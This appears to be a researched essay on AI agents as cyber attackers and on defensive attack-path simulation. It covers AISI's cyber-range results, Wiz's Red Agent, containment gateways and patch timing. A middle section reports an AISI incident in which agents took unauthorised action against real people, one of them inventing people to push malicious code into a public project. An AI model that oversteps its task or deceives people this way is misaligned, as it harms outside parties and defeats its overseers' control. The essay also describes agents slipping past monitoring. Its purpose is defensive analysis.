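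The agents began with an ordinary researcher's access to a virtual machine and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a five-step path to taking over other users' workloads and spent less than £150 on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI doesn't report running an attack-path simulation for comparison, and Risk Engine's simulation would not have started from a legitimate researcher's account.

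The engineers also asked models to review the platform's source code without attacking anything. This method produced the most reports of serious flaws, but they were the least reliable. Many described flaws that were impossible to exploit or that another part of the system already guarded against. Senior engineers spent so much time sorting through the reports that this method, though the easiest to start, took the most human effort. This supports Wiz's decision to report only what the agent has proved.

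### Zero Energy

AISI also builds cyber ranges, practice networks for attackers. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, it tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used per attempt improved results by a similar amount, and the researchers saw no sign of a limit. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had completed both ranges by May.

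AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from SpecterOps, the developer of BloodHound. It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows domains for corporate, management and research systems. As Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the agents started on a machine with network access but no credentials for the domains. They had to obtain the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, of the research domain's main administrator. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

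| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Each exercise that KTH used to test DynaMAL had a built-in solution. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that nobody planted a route through this network, so the models had to find weaknesses its builders didn't know about. Their 12 successes in 12 runs are strong evidence, but they all come from one network and are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

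The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections for stored credentials, and no security staff were watching. A router misconfigured by mistake also let the agents reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Specialists had designed, secured and reviewed this network, but it still differed from their plans, so a simulation based on those plans would have left out the shortcut.

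Zero Energy had no cloud identities, so it doesn't measure how well agents follow chains of cloud permissions. The exercise on AISI's own platform is better evidence for that.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports slightly less alarming results. The model solved all of Irregular's individual network-attack challenges but failed against fully hardened targets. Irregular and AISI evidently set different standards for "hardened".

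The harness, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, also affects the result. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished the attack. A cheap harness then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*. Red Agent's results therefore depend on Wiz's harness as well as on the models inside it.

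The agent's results also depend on its token budget. Wiz reports using about 115 billion tokens a week on 150,000 applications and APIs, or roughly 770,000 for each. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 95 times as many. The comparison is rough because one web application is a much smaller target than a whole network. But if results keep improving as token use increases, an attacker who wants one company's model weights could search its applications far more thoroughly than a service that divides its effort among thousands of targets.

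### Keeping an attacking agent within limits

Wiz describes Red Agent's attacks as safe and its checks on leaked credentials as non-disruptive. Wiz keeps the product's documentation behind a login, so outsiders can't see exactly which actions it forbids the agent to take.

Proving that a weakness is exploitable can require the agent to read or change production data that a customer would prefer to leave alone. On an airline's system, the agent gained access to two years of passengers' personal data and to controls for changing active bookings. It could prove that it had access to the data by reading a record, but fully proving that it could change bookings would mean changing someone's flight. A customer can reduce the risk by creating a fake passenger and booking for the agent to alter.

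Permission is another difficulty, because a customer can authorise attacks on its own data but not on the data of its supplier's other customers. On the members-only community platform, the agent also checked whether the flaw would give access to other organisations' communities.

Agents can also go beyond their task. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a security challenge in which the agents had open internet access. In 10 runs, they took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

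Nine of the 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, about one in five of the 43 runs it took part in. The conditions were unusual because AISI had turned off the developers' filters, and some instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering because it hadn't thought this necessary.

An agent that attacks public websites needs some internet access, so Wiz can't cut it off entirely. Wiz can instead send all the agent's traffic through a gateway that passes requests only to addresses the customer has approved. The gateway enforces this limit whatever the model does. AISI had similarly tightened its internet controls by October and had begun monitoring evaluations as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

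Such restrictions put defenders at a disadvantage. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. For example, a criminal can run an agent even if it might crash the customer's booking system.

### Does anyone notice the attack?

Red Agent reports flaws, but Wiz's announcements don't mention measuring whether the customer's staff or software detected the agent. A customer could check this by comparing the times of the agent's requests with its own alerts. This would be a realistic test of detecting the break-in, but not of detecting later steps that exist only in the graph.

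AISI made this comparison on its research platform, where the staging copy had the same monitoring as the real one. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials.

Skyhawk Security sells a product that is supposed to check a customer's existing defenses against every step of an attack path. According to SiliconANGLE's *Skyhawk Security adds agentic AI to validate cloud defenses in real time* (2025), the product connects to the customer's firewalls, endpoint protection and log monitoring. For each step, it determines whether the firewalls or endpoint protection would block the attacker and whether the monitoring would raise an alert. Where it finds a gap, it drafts a new detection rule.

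Skyhawk calls this validation and says its red team doesn't disrupt the live environment. SiliconANGLE doesn't explain whether the product carries out the steps or predicts the result from the settings. The difference matters because in the COHORT experiments, many firewall filters looked correct to an AI reviewer but failed when Caldera repeated the attack. If Skyhawk's product only reads the settings, it could make the same mistake. A customer can check by carrying out a step that the product marks as detected and seeing whether an alert appears.

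### Attackers with the same tools

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, November 2026) reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Many attackers combined cheap open models with programs designed for red teams. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, lists the advantages the agency saw in these programs: speed, exhaustive search, immediate learning from failure and low running costs. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

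This is fairly good news for simulation, because its virtual attackers also use known methods. Google's assumption that the attacker never gives up, once pessimistic, is a fair description of a program like GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median run on Zero Energy cost $168.

The NCSC also found the attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect, although it warned that future tools may be stealthier. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of evasion challenges, almost the same rate as its predecessor. For now, a company that reads its security alerts may be more likely to catch an AI attacker than a careful human one.

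AI agents are likely to make estimates of attack times less accurate. In the earlier example based on KTH's method, an attacker needed 12 days to break into a notebook server and reached the weights sooner through an engineer's account, on day 11. Suppose an AI agent cuts the 12 days to two but can't trick the engineer any faster. It would then reach the weights through the notebook server on day 5, so the company should repair the server first. A simulation with times based on human attackers would still recommend blocking the route through the engineer's account first.

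### Is every six hours often enough?

Suppose an administrator accidentally opens a path to the weights at a random moment between two simulation runs, which are six hours apart. An attacker starts on it immediately. The next run reveals the path, and the staff need *r* hours to close it. If the attacker needs *a* hours, the chance that the weights are gone before the repair is (6 + *r* − *a*) / 6, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1:

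| Time to repair | Attack takes 1 hour | Attack takes 5.3 hours | Attack takes 15.4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| 4 hours | 100% | 78% | 0% |
| 12 hours | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two longer times are GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest and median runs on Zero Energy. A four-step path through a badly protected notebook would probably take less time.

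Running the simulation every hour would help only a company that also makes repairs quickly. If repairs took 24 hours, all three attackers would still succeed every time, but if they took four, the 5.3-hour attacker would always be too late. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC responded to Zero Energy by advising organisations to patch within hours and to expose less to the internet.

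Neither change stops the one-hour attacker. To do that, the company has to prevent the mistake, for example with a cloud policy that blocks any request to give a training machine a public address. A simulation can help the company decide where it most needs such policies by showing which machines an attacker could use to reach the weights.

### Flaws that nobody has exploited yet

Risk Engine leaves out published vulnerabilities with no known exploitation. The filter made sense when writing an exploit took a specialist days or weeks, but AI agents reduce the effort. The Next Web mentions an agent that built a working exploit for a macOS flaw in four hours.

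The filter probably still suits a typical company for now, since the evidence so far doesn't show that it has failed. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers fixed vulnerabilities at record rates in 2026, but that experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation by early November. The increase the NCSC reported three weeks later involved familiar weaknesses.

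It remains riskier for a company whose model weights might be the target of the first exploit. In Zero Energy, the models devised new techniques to get past obstacles, which adds to that worry.

Such a company could list its internet-facing machines and, if its tool allows it, start one simulation from each, as suggested earlier for Capital One's firewall. If a simulation reaches the weights, the company should narrow the starting machine's permissions now, even if no one has found a flaw in that machine.
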